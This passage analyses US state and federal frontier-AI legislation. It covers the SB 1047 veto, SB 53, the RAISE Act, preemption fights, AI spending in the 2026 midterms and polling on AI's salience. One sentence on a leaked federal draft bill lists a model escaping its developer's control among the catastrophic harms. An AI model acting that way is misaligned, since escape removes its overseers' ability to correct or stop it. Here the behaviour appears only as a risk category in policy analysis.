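Supporters mainly argued that the leading companies had already promised to test dangerous models, but no law made them keep those promises. Some of the promises were part of commitments that the White House arranged in 2023, and others accompanied the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Kohler and Klaus add that developers already had a legal duty to take reasonable care that their products did not injure others. This duty comes from the common law of torts, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness. The amended bill used the same "reasonable care" standard, so it mostly spelled out what that duty meant for very large models.

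Supporters wanted the bill partly because an injured person can sue only after the harm, which is little use after an engineered pandemic. The bill would have let the state act earlier, against a company that refused to test. They also thought there was little time, because Anthropic had warned that serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

#### The case against it

The critics' best argument was about who should be responsible for how a general-purpose technology is used. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, objects that the bill would have held developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and compares this to penalizing carmakers for accidents. But carmakers are responsible for careless design and must meet safety standards before they sell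 a car, which weakens the comparison. The objection is stronger for open models. After publishing a model, a developer cannot recall the copies or supervise the people who modify them, so it might reasonably decide not to publish.

Critics also doubted that anyone yet knew what good practice was. Auditors would have had to judge developers against standards that did not exist, and courts might then have treated the auditors' first guesses as the legal minimum. Kohler and Klaus reply that independent audits could help create the standards. Both effects are possible, and which would be larger depends on how quickly regulators can correct early mistakes.

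The third objection was the harm caused by delay. Bailey argues that slowing AI development also slows drug discovery and treatments for rare diseases, so some people die who would otherwise have lived. Whether that loss outweighs the risks the bill was meant to reduce depends partly on how much moral weight each deserves and partly on long-run effects, and legislators' votes can't settle either question.

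Astral Codex Ten tried to test the claim that the bill would devastate the industry. The day before the veto, prediction markets (where people bet on future events) gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. The veto cut that to zero, so if the bill threatened AI companies, their shares should have risen by about a third of the damage investors expected. Four large AI-related stocks, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft, rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the NASDAQ index. This is decent evidence against devastation, since a bill expected to cut those companies' value by a tenth should have produced a rise of around 3%. The test can't rule out a modest loss, because an expected loss of 1% would have produced a rise of only about a third of a percentage point, far less than these shares often move in a day for no clear reason. It also leaves out private startups, which critics claimed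 to worry about most.

### The veto

Newsom waited until almost his deadline to veto the bill. In his message, he accepted its safety goals, promised to keep working with the legislature and announced a new effort to design safeguards, with Li among the advisers. He also noted that most of the world's leading AI companies are in California.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill, which seem to be in tension. He argued that it covered too little, because regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give Californians "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that it covered too much, because it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used that model in a high-risk setting.

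Astral Codex Ten calls the first reason insincere, arguing that nobody in the debate wanted the bill to cover small models. Opponents had spent months demanding the reverse. But the two complaints are consistent if Newsom believed that the state should regulate how people use AI, regardless of the model's size. That is a real position, close to Bailey's, but it offers little protection against a terrorist who adapts a powerful model and ignores California's rules on use. Newsom also had a point about size, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss models it was meant to catch. The bill partly addressed this by having a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

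The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), the official file of that year's vetoes, lists the Senate's requirement as 27 votes, and the bill had received 30. The Assembly needed 54, and the bill had received 48. The lack of an override is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the legislature had not overridden any governor in more than forty years and would almost certainly have let this veto stand regardless.

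### Four explanations

People on the two sides drew opposite lessons from these events. Bailey took the veto as a sign that alarm about catastrophic risk was giving way to a more measured conversation. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the public and the legislature were already on the supporters' side, and expected a victory within a few years. To see how much the evidence supports either view, it helps to compare four explanations for the bill's failure:

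- Lawmakers are hostile to regulating frontier AI.
- Lawmakers are willing, but this governor will not put such duties on frontier developers.
- Lawmakers and the governor are both willing, but this text was a bad one.
- Lawmakers and the governor would have accepted even this text, but industry lobbying changed the governor's mind.

We can compare them using Bayes' rule, as we did with the two possible results of the pilot bill. Suppose someone began the year thinking each of the four was 25% likely. The likelihoods below are rough judgments, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

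| Explanation | Chance that both chambers pass the bill | Chance of a veto, if they pass it | Chance of both | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile lawmakers | 5% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Unwilling governor | 70% | 90% | 63% | 37% |
| Bad text | 70% | 80% | 56% | 33% |
| Industry lobbying | 60% | 80% | 48% | 28% |

The chance of passage is a little lower under the lobbying explanation because the companies also lobbied legislators. The chance of a veto is high in the last three rows because each explanation gives the governor a reason to refuse. For comparison, Newsom vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached him that year.

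Almost all the change in belief comes from the first row. Hostile lawmakers would have had many chances to stop the bill quietly in committee, but it got through every time. Some legislators, however, may have voted for it to get credit for a popular position while expecting a veto, since prediction markets gave the bill one chance in three at the end. If hostile lawmakers would have passed the bill 25% of the time, and the governor would have vetoed it in 80% of those cases, the probability that lawmakers are hostile falls to 11%, still less than half its starting value. That motive is a weaker explanation for the 32 to 1 vote in May, because Newsom's decision was then four months away and much harder to predict.

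The August votes are stronger evidence than votes on a minor bill would have been, because the bill passed despite opposition from large developers. For the foundation choosing between a state bill, pressure on companies and research, the result removes one reason to avoid state legislatures, the fear that lawmakers would reject any bill that mentioned catastrophe. But it does so only for one legislature in one year. California's legislature is heavily Democratic and used to writing rules that other states copy, so the votes are much weaker evidence about Texas or the US Congress.

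The campaign also showed which developers would oppose binding rules, something meetings and voluntary pledges had not done. It could not show how developers would behave under such rules, since none took effect. Like the pilot bill, it did not show whether such a law would do good or harm in the long run.

### Why one bill can't separate the rest

The other three explanations are that the governor, the text or the lobbyists killed the bill. They end up within nine percentage points of one another, and most of that gap comes from the guesses in the table. The veto was 80% to 90% likely under all three, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one to another, and anyone who is now sure of one must be relying on something else.

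The veto message doesn't show why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A governor who disliked the bill's text would criticize the text, but so would one who opposed all such rules or was repaying donors, because he couldn't admit either motive. Newsom's other decisions are only a little more informative. He signed several AI bills that September, including a ban on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), so he was not against AI rules in general. He also vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems. The California State Senate file lists his reasons, which were that the bill would disrupt existing projects and require spending outside the budget. SB 892 was far less contested than SB 1047, so Newsom did not need pressure from a billionaire to veto an AI bill.

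The evidence that lobbying worked is about access to Newsom. Astral Codex Ten names Ron Conway, a technology investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. When opponents tried to remove Newsom from office in a 2021 recall election, Conway rallied technology companies to the governor's side and gave $200,000. Conway reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, as did the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. This makes it plausible that lobbying worked, but Newsom would have had the same allies if he had already disliked the bill. The lobbying explanation also overlaps with the governor explanation, because if it depends on Newsom's personal obligations to particular donors, it is largely about Newsom himself.

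The effects of the bill's text and of the lobbying are just as hard to separate. Kohler and Klaus think the bill drew so much opposition partly because its first version had perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that alarmed people who work on open models. If they are right, bad drafting early in the year created opposition that continued through later versions. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, suggested afterwards that supporters break it into pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency rules, and predicted that a serious effort on any of them would produce something sensible. Astral Codex Ten replied that supporters had already weakened the bill and that the big companies had ignored the concessions, and asked for evidence that any opponents would accept a slightly weaker version.

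The record partly supports each of them. Anthropic changed its position after the August amendments, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. But the amendments came after most of the opposition had organized, so these three companies' continued opposition in August is weak evidence about how they would have responded to the same text in February.

An experiment to separate these causes would have changed one and kept the others fixed. But in 2024 there was one governor, one final text and one lobbying campaign, all in the same few weeks. More detail about those weeks can help only if it would differ depending on which explanation is true, and most of what is public would not.

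The foundation's next step depends on why the bill failed. If Governor Newsom was the obstacle, it should wait until his term ends in January 2027 or take the bill to another state. If the problem was the text, it should pay for better drafting. If the problem was lobbying, it needs allies with money and influence, and a better draft will not save the bill. The foundation would also have to allow for the opposition that the first campaign mobilized.

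A second bill would only partly show why SB 1047 was vetoed. Suppose the legislature passes a milder bill and the same governor signs it, as Newsom did with Wiener's narrower SB 53 in 2025. Say the chance of his signing was 15% if he had been unwilling all along, 70% if the old text was the problem, and 50% if lobbying was, because a milder bill also gives companies less reason to lobby. Starting from the probabilities in the table, his signature would lower the probability that he was unwilling from 37% to 13%, and raise the probability of bad text to 54% and of industry lobbying to 33%. The signature would be strong evidence that he hadn't been unwilling all along, but it would barely distinguish the other two explanations, because a milder bill changes both the text and the lobbying. To distinguish them, sponsors would need to offer much the same text where the industry has less influence,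 which is hard because companies tend to lobby wherever a bill would bind them.

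## Later state laws and the 2026 elections

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills and Newsom considered both, so they are about as close to a repeated trial as AI policy has come. But a lot changed between them, so explaining why the first bill failed requires working out which change mattered.

### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

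SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article written for the AI news site Transformer shortly before the final votes, adds that developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

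Legislators weakened the bill as it progressed. They raised the annual revenue threshold for counting as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. About two weeks before the final votes, they also deleted a requirement for outside audits, which would not have started until 2030.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable | No ban |
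| Safety plans | Required, but exempt from public records law | Developers must publish and follow them |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Final Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Veto | Signature |

In Casper and colleagues' terms, SB 1047 combined process regulation with a substantive limit on what developers could release, while SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, understates this difference by calling SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

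The vote counts come from PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* confirms the last of them. SB 53 got eleven more yes votes in the Assembly than SB 1047. The Senate's final tallies on the two bills were almost identical even though SB 53 was far milder, so most senators probably voted by party or on the general idea rather than the details. The Senate's earlier 37 to 0 vote for SB 53, in May 2025, is weak evidence because the Assembly added the duty to publish safety frameworks afterwards.

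The companies' complaints changed as the bill did. In 2024 they warned about liability and the danger to startups. In 2025, Transformer reports, they objected to needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in private meetings with Wiener's office. In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

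Newsom also had an expert report from the working group he had announced with the veto. It mostly recommended the policies he had rejected. The main omission was liability, which the report hardly discussed. It favored outside verification, but legislators later removed that from SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* confirms that the law reflects the group's work.

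National politics had also changed by the time Newsom signed the law. Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework. Transformer adds that he might run for president in 2028, and that having stood up to large technology companies could help him.

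### Which explanations of the veto survive

Newsom's signing of SB 53 rules out the simplest version of the unwilling-governor explanation, that he would never put safety duties on frontier developers. The earlier calculation left that explanation at 13% after he signed, but it treated his willingness as fixed. He may have been unwilling in 2024 and changed his mind after his own experts reported and Congress left the field open. If an unwilling governor had a 45% chance of changing his mind by 2025, instead of the 15% assumed earlier, the explanation stands at 31% after his signature, with bad text at 43% and lobbying at 26%. In that case, the second trial is much less informative, because the governor had changed between the two.

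Flaws in the bill's text remain the most likely explanation for the 2024 veto under either set of numbers. The working group did not address liability, which supports this explanation only slightly, because Newsom chose the group and the companies had fought hardest over liability. A weaker version of the lobbying explanation also remains plausible. Companies lobbied against SB 53 and lost, so they could not dictate Newsom's vetoes, but they also fought less hard than in 2024.

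How much people learned from the signing of SB 53 depends on what they expected. Dean Ball, the SB 1047 critic who had suggested breaking that bill into pieces, put the chance of SB 53 becoming law by the end of September at about 75%, so the signing shouldn't have changed his mind much. A veto would have taught him more.

It matters more to the foundation that SB 53 left several parts of SB 1047 untested. Newsom has never had to decide on outside audits or a shutdown requirement without a ban on release attached, so his signature on SB 53 is almost no evidence of whether he would sign a bill with only one of those two requirements. A campaign for audits would start roughly where it stood in 2024, except that a panel the governor appointed now supports outside checks.

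### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a test case with a different legislature and governor. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, led the push for the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophic risks that could injure more than 50 people. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future, a political group funded by OpenAI investors and executives, opposed the original bill but went along with the modified version that became law.

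In both states, the industry fought a stronger proposal and a milder one became law. This makes it less likely that SB 53 passed only because of something peculiar to Newsom. The foundation can also tentatively infer that large Democratic states will currently enact reporting duties over company objections, but few limits on what companies may build or release, though two such states are a small and unrepresentative sample.

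### Attempts to override state laws

By November 2025, after the moratorium failed, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to stop states from making such rules (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump proposed a framework that would bar states from enacting their own AI rules and leave Congress to set a national standard. Brown and colleagues found little movement on the framework in Washington by June 2026.

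That same month, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

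People who oppose preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, want different things, so these failures are not necessarily votes for AI regulation. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the June draft for their own reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. A member of Congress can defend a state's right to protect its consumers without wanting any rules for frontier models. The June draft also combined audits with preemption, so the reaction to it is poor evidence of what people think of audits alone.

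The threat of preemption lowers the value of a state law to the foundation, even if Congress never acts on it. In the campaign example, a 30% chance that Congress overrides the law before it does any good would reduce the prize from 10 to 7 and the expected value of campaigning from 2 to 0.5. If the chance were above 40%, the campaign would not be worth running. Congress has not yet overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the 2026 midterms, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

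### AI money in the 2026 elections

The midterms looked like a much bigger test, since millions of people voted and the AI industry spent heavily on both sides. Most of the money came through two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

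The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for Bores and more than $8.1 million against him, or roughly $23 million, so the exact amount spent on his race is uncertain by a couple of million dollars.

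Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had supported the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Before the vote, the head of Public First said of the two men, "We win either way." Leading the Future's side could claim that voters had rejected the author of a frontier AI law, but against Lasher, Bores was nearly as likely to lose whether or not voters in the district wanted frontier rules. His rivals had also attacked him as a pawn in a fight between two companies, so some voters may have been objecting to the money spent on his behalf.

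Wiener's victory in November is just as hard to interpret. He won the seat that Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, was leaving. Three weeks before the election, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported, citing *Punchbowl News*, that Public First Action, a group substantially funded by Anthropic, had put "another $3 million" behind him, which implies a higher total. Wiener was already San Francisco's state senator, with a long record on other subjects. His win is consistent with voters caring about AI safety, but also with most of them never having heard of SB 53.

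#### The general election

Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. That claim is based on *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, which leaves out the many candidates the networks supported in safe seats. The often-repeated total of $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns is also a misleading measure of AI's influence. It comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which counts cryptocurrency and AI money together, and more than $64 million of it was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio.

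AI money in some of the contested races went as follows, by White's count:

| Race | AI money | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from the Public First network, in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
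| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from the Public First network, against his opponent | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |

Stan puts the South Carolina figure higher, at $4.8 million. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the candidate it backed in Alabama also lost. The losing candidates had support from groups with opposite aims but belonged to the same party, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress.

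A result like Graham's is weak evidence about whether voters care about frontier AI rules. Suppose Graham had a 55% chance of losing if South Carolinians were indifferent to those rules and a 60% chance if they cared. Someone who thought indifference and caring equally likely beforehand should put the probability that they cared at 52% after the loss. Graham and the opposing candidate, Annie Andrews, also differed on most other subjects, and no election isolates the effect of a candidate's position on AI.

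The networks also chose where to spend, which distorts their record. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The crypto network Fairshake, on which AI donors modeled their own groups, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A win in a safe seat would have happened under almost any theory of what voters think about AI, so it provides almost no evidence about their views.

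The spenders' behavior may be more revealing. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, after spending more than $8 million against Bores alone. Observers who spoke to Sledge think the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, since these donors had their own money at stake, but they may simply have disliked the publicity from the New York primary.

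#### Data centers

Much of the anger about AI in 2026 was directed at data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape key races. One candidate, Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". On the day of the midterms, according to Stan, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

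The ballot measures are much better evidence than the candidates' results, because each covered a single issue. They show that voters in those places did not want data centers, and 40 out of 41 is hard to explain any other way. But someone can vote against a local data center because of noise or electricity bills and have no opinion on whether OpenAI should publish a safety framework. A ballot measure on frontier AI rules would be a more direct test, though organizers would have to pay for a statewide campaign.

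Lawmakers can probably conclude only that backing a frontier AI law did not doom a candidate in a strongly Democratic district. Wiener went to Congress after writing such a law, and Lasher won his primary after supporting one. Bores had warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers, and his defeat might still do so. The election also changed who is in Congress, but Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, cautions that as a freshman Wiener may have little power over AI policy, even in a majority that seems ready to regulate it.

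### A draft bill tested by a leak

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, giving the proposal a public test that Anthropic had not planned. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws, though it borrowed wording from SB 53.

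Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legal language for a few offices and left out some things it wanted. That is a fair description of how bills get written, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for. On that view, the draft is better evidence than Anthropic's public statements of what the company would settle for.

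*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that within four days the company had promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which it said was not precise enough. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was addressing marginal objections while missing the bill's central problem. The leak therefore drew reactions to particular clauses, which the single veto of SB 1047 did not, and it did so in days without using up a legislative session.

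A foundation could get some of the same benefit by publishing its own draft before looking for a sponsor. It would learn which clauses its allies can't accept and perhaps which ones companies would fight. Legislators' views would be harder to learn this way. Most of the people who responded publicly to Anthropic's draft were advocates and journalists, and no member of Congress had to vote on it.

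## Polls and survey experiments on how much the public cares

Anthropic's leaked draft drew reactions mostly from people who already follow AI policy. A polling firm can survey a random sample of the rest of the public within a week, for a small fraction of what a campaign costs. Pollsters did so many times in 2026 and found that large majorities of Americans want rules for AI, but almost nobody names AI as the country's biggest problem. Support for a policy is separate from salience, or how much people care about the issue, so even a bill with 70% support can lose its author votes if most of the few people who would vote on the issue oppose it.

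### Which side people take

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. In the poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

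Quinnipiac University got even higher numbers from 1,202 adults in the same week. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91% called guardrails on AI important, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. Few people will tell an interviewer that guardrails are unimportant, so the 91% is not very informative. Agree/disagree items have a similar weakness, because some respondents agree with almost any statement. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos item of this kind, in which 63% agreed that products and services using AI "make me nervous". Some of them might also have agreed that AI products made them hopeful.

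Questions that state a tradeoff are more useful. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development of AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. But they disagreed on who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A foundation that treats the preference for careful development as support for a state bill would overestimate that support.

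It is unclear whether public concern about the pace of AI has fallen since February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% in February, YouGov (2026) gives 71% in early May, and AP-NORC gives 64% in September. The Pew and AP-NORC figures are close, but Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, well above AP-NORC's figure. Concern may have fallen, or the answer options may account for the whole difference.

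Pollsters have to repeat a question to detect change, as Gallup has done with workers. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% now worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. That is still far fewer than the seven in ten Americans who told Quinnipiac University in March that AI would cut jobs (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so most people who expect job losses seem to expect them to fall on others.

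### How much weight they give it

Pollsters measure AI's salience in several ways, and the results range from about 1% to 35%. Open questions are the strictest measure, because respondents have to think of AI unprompted. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series regularly asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem. It has no separate category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", and someone who answers "losing my job to AI" might be counted under unemployment instead. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters for the one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. Its *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that at least 4% gave.

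In a forced ranking, respondents choose a fixed number of issues from a list, so one issue can gain only if another loses. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) used this format, asking senior congressional staff to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Their answers are only indirect evidence of what voters care about, but they show what the people who advise lawmakers believe. If staff think voters don't care about AI, that belief will affect how members vote even if it is wrong.

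Rating questions are the most lenient, because respondents judge each issue separately and can call all of them important.

| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March to September 2026 | Open: the country's most important problem | Computers and technology: never above 1% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026, registered voters | Open: one issue candidates should discuss | AI: below 4% |
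| Punchbowl News, April 2026, senior congressional staff | Forced ranking: three issues that will matter most to voters | AI and data centers: 6%. Inflation: 93% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October 2026, 1,119 adults, reported by EconoTimes | Rating: among the most important issues in your vote | AI: 35%. Economy: 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October 2026, registered voters, reported by EconoTimes | Rating: extremely important to your vote for Congress | Data center construction: 30%. Iran: 47% |

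Respondents in the AP-NORC poll could name several issues as among the most important, so the 35% who named AI will not necessarily vote on it. The cost of living was named by 84%, health care by 69% and the Iran war by 64%. With the economy and AI included, the shares for these five issues add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of them. Party comparisons on rating questions can also mislead. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a higher Democratic rating for AI need not mean that Democrats rank it higher relative to other issues.

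The open-ended questions are probably closest to what a legislator needs to know, though they miss people for whom AI is a strong second or third concern. On these numbers, few voters would currently punish a legislator for opposing a frontier AI bill. For now, the foundation would do better to work with committee staff than to threaten members with their constituents' anger. The polls don't measure how much more a public campaign could make voters care about AI.

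#### Conjoint experiments

Researchers can also infer how much weight people give an issue from their choices, without asking them directly. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options, such as imaginary candidates, whose features vary at random. Because the features are random, researchers can calculate how much each one changes an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the others. If sharing a respondent's view on AI rules raised a candidate's chance by 4 percentage points, and sharing their view on health care raised it by 20, AI would have a fifth of the weight of health care.

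*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, uses the method to compare kinds of regulation. Each respondent judges nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differ in whether they aim to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, and in whether government authorities or technology firms are in charge. This design can show which features of a rule people would give up to get others, but measuring how much they care about AI would require comparing it with unrelated issues.

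Conjoint experiments have their own bias because they show every respondent a candidate's position on AI, which many real voters never learn.

### How wording moves support but not votes

In a Politico poll, support for data centers depended heavily on the details in the question. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50. The California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 relied on the same sensitivity to details.

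In a district with 100,000 voters, adding a $50 cost to the question would lower support by 25 points, or 25,000 people. If 1% of voters would choose a candidate based on this issue, the highest share that Gallup's technology category reached, only about 250 of those 25,000 would change their vote. A legislator who cares only about re-election would therefore have hardly any more reason to act. The 1% is a guess, and it would be higher in a town where someone is about to build a data center.

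How much voters care about an issue matters much less when it is on the ballot by itself. A voter who cares mostly about prices can reject a data center without giving up anything on prices. This helps explain why the votes on ballot measures in November 2026 were so lopsided while AI money did so little in the candidates' races. If support for frontier AI rules is broad but shallow, a ballot measure might turn it into law more easily than a campaign to elect sympathetic legislators.

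### Experiments on messages

Polls measure what people already think. To learn how a message would affect people's views, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and compare their answers afterwards.

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination or job losses. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than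 about catastrophic risks.

This is good evidence against the idea that individual people have a fixed stock of worry, but the critics' case is mostly about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks that case into steps, including that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this hype crowds out work on current harms. Each step needs its own evidence, and the first is doubtful because the launch of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The result weakens one reason for the foundation to keep catastrophe out of its public messages. It doesn't show that such messages raise the issue's salience, since people can worry more about catastrophe and still vote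 based on grocery prices.

#### How quickly persuasion fades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments on other subjects, but it is relevant to anyone who tests messages because it measured participants' attitudes again later. Immediately after a text conversation, an AI system had moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points and expert human persuaders by 7.3. At the follow-up, the AI's effect was 1.9 points and the humans' was 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

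One of the experiments measured behavior, in this case donations to Save the Children. In it, 1,525 people talked to an AI and 1,019 talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Each participant could then donate some of a £1 bonus, and the researchers compared these gifts with those of a control group that had chatted about something non-political. The AI raised more than the canvassers. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

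A foundation that tests its messages and measures opinion straight afterwards could therefore overestimate their lasting effect several times over. Measuring the lasting effect is also expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two groups on a yes-or-no question, with support near half, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For an effect of 12.9 points that is about 240 people. For 1.9 points it is about 11,000. Asking the same people before and after reduces the number, but a test that reliably measures lasting effects still costs far more than an ordinary poll.

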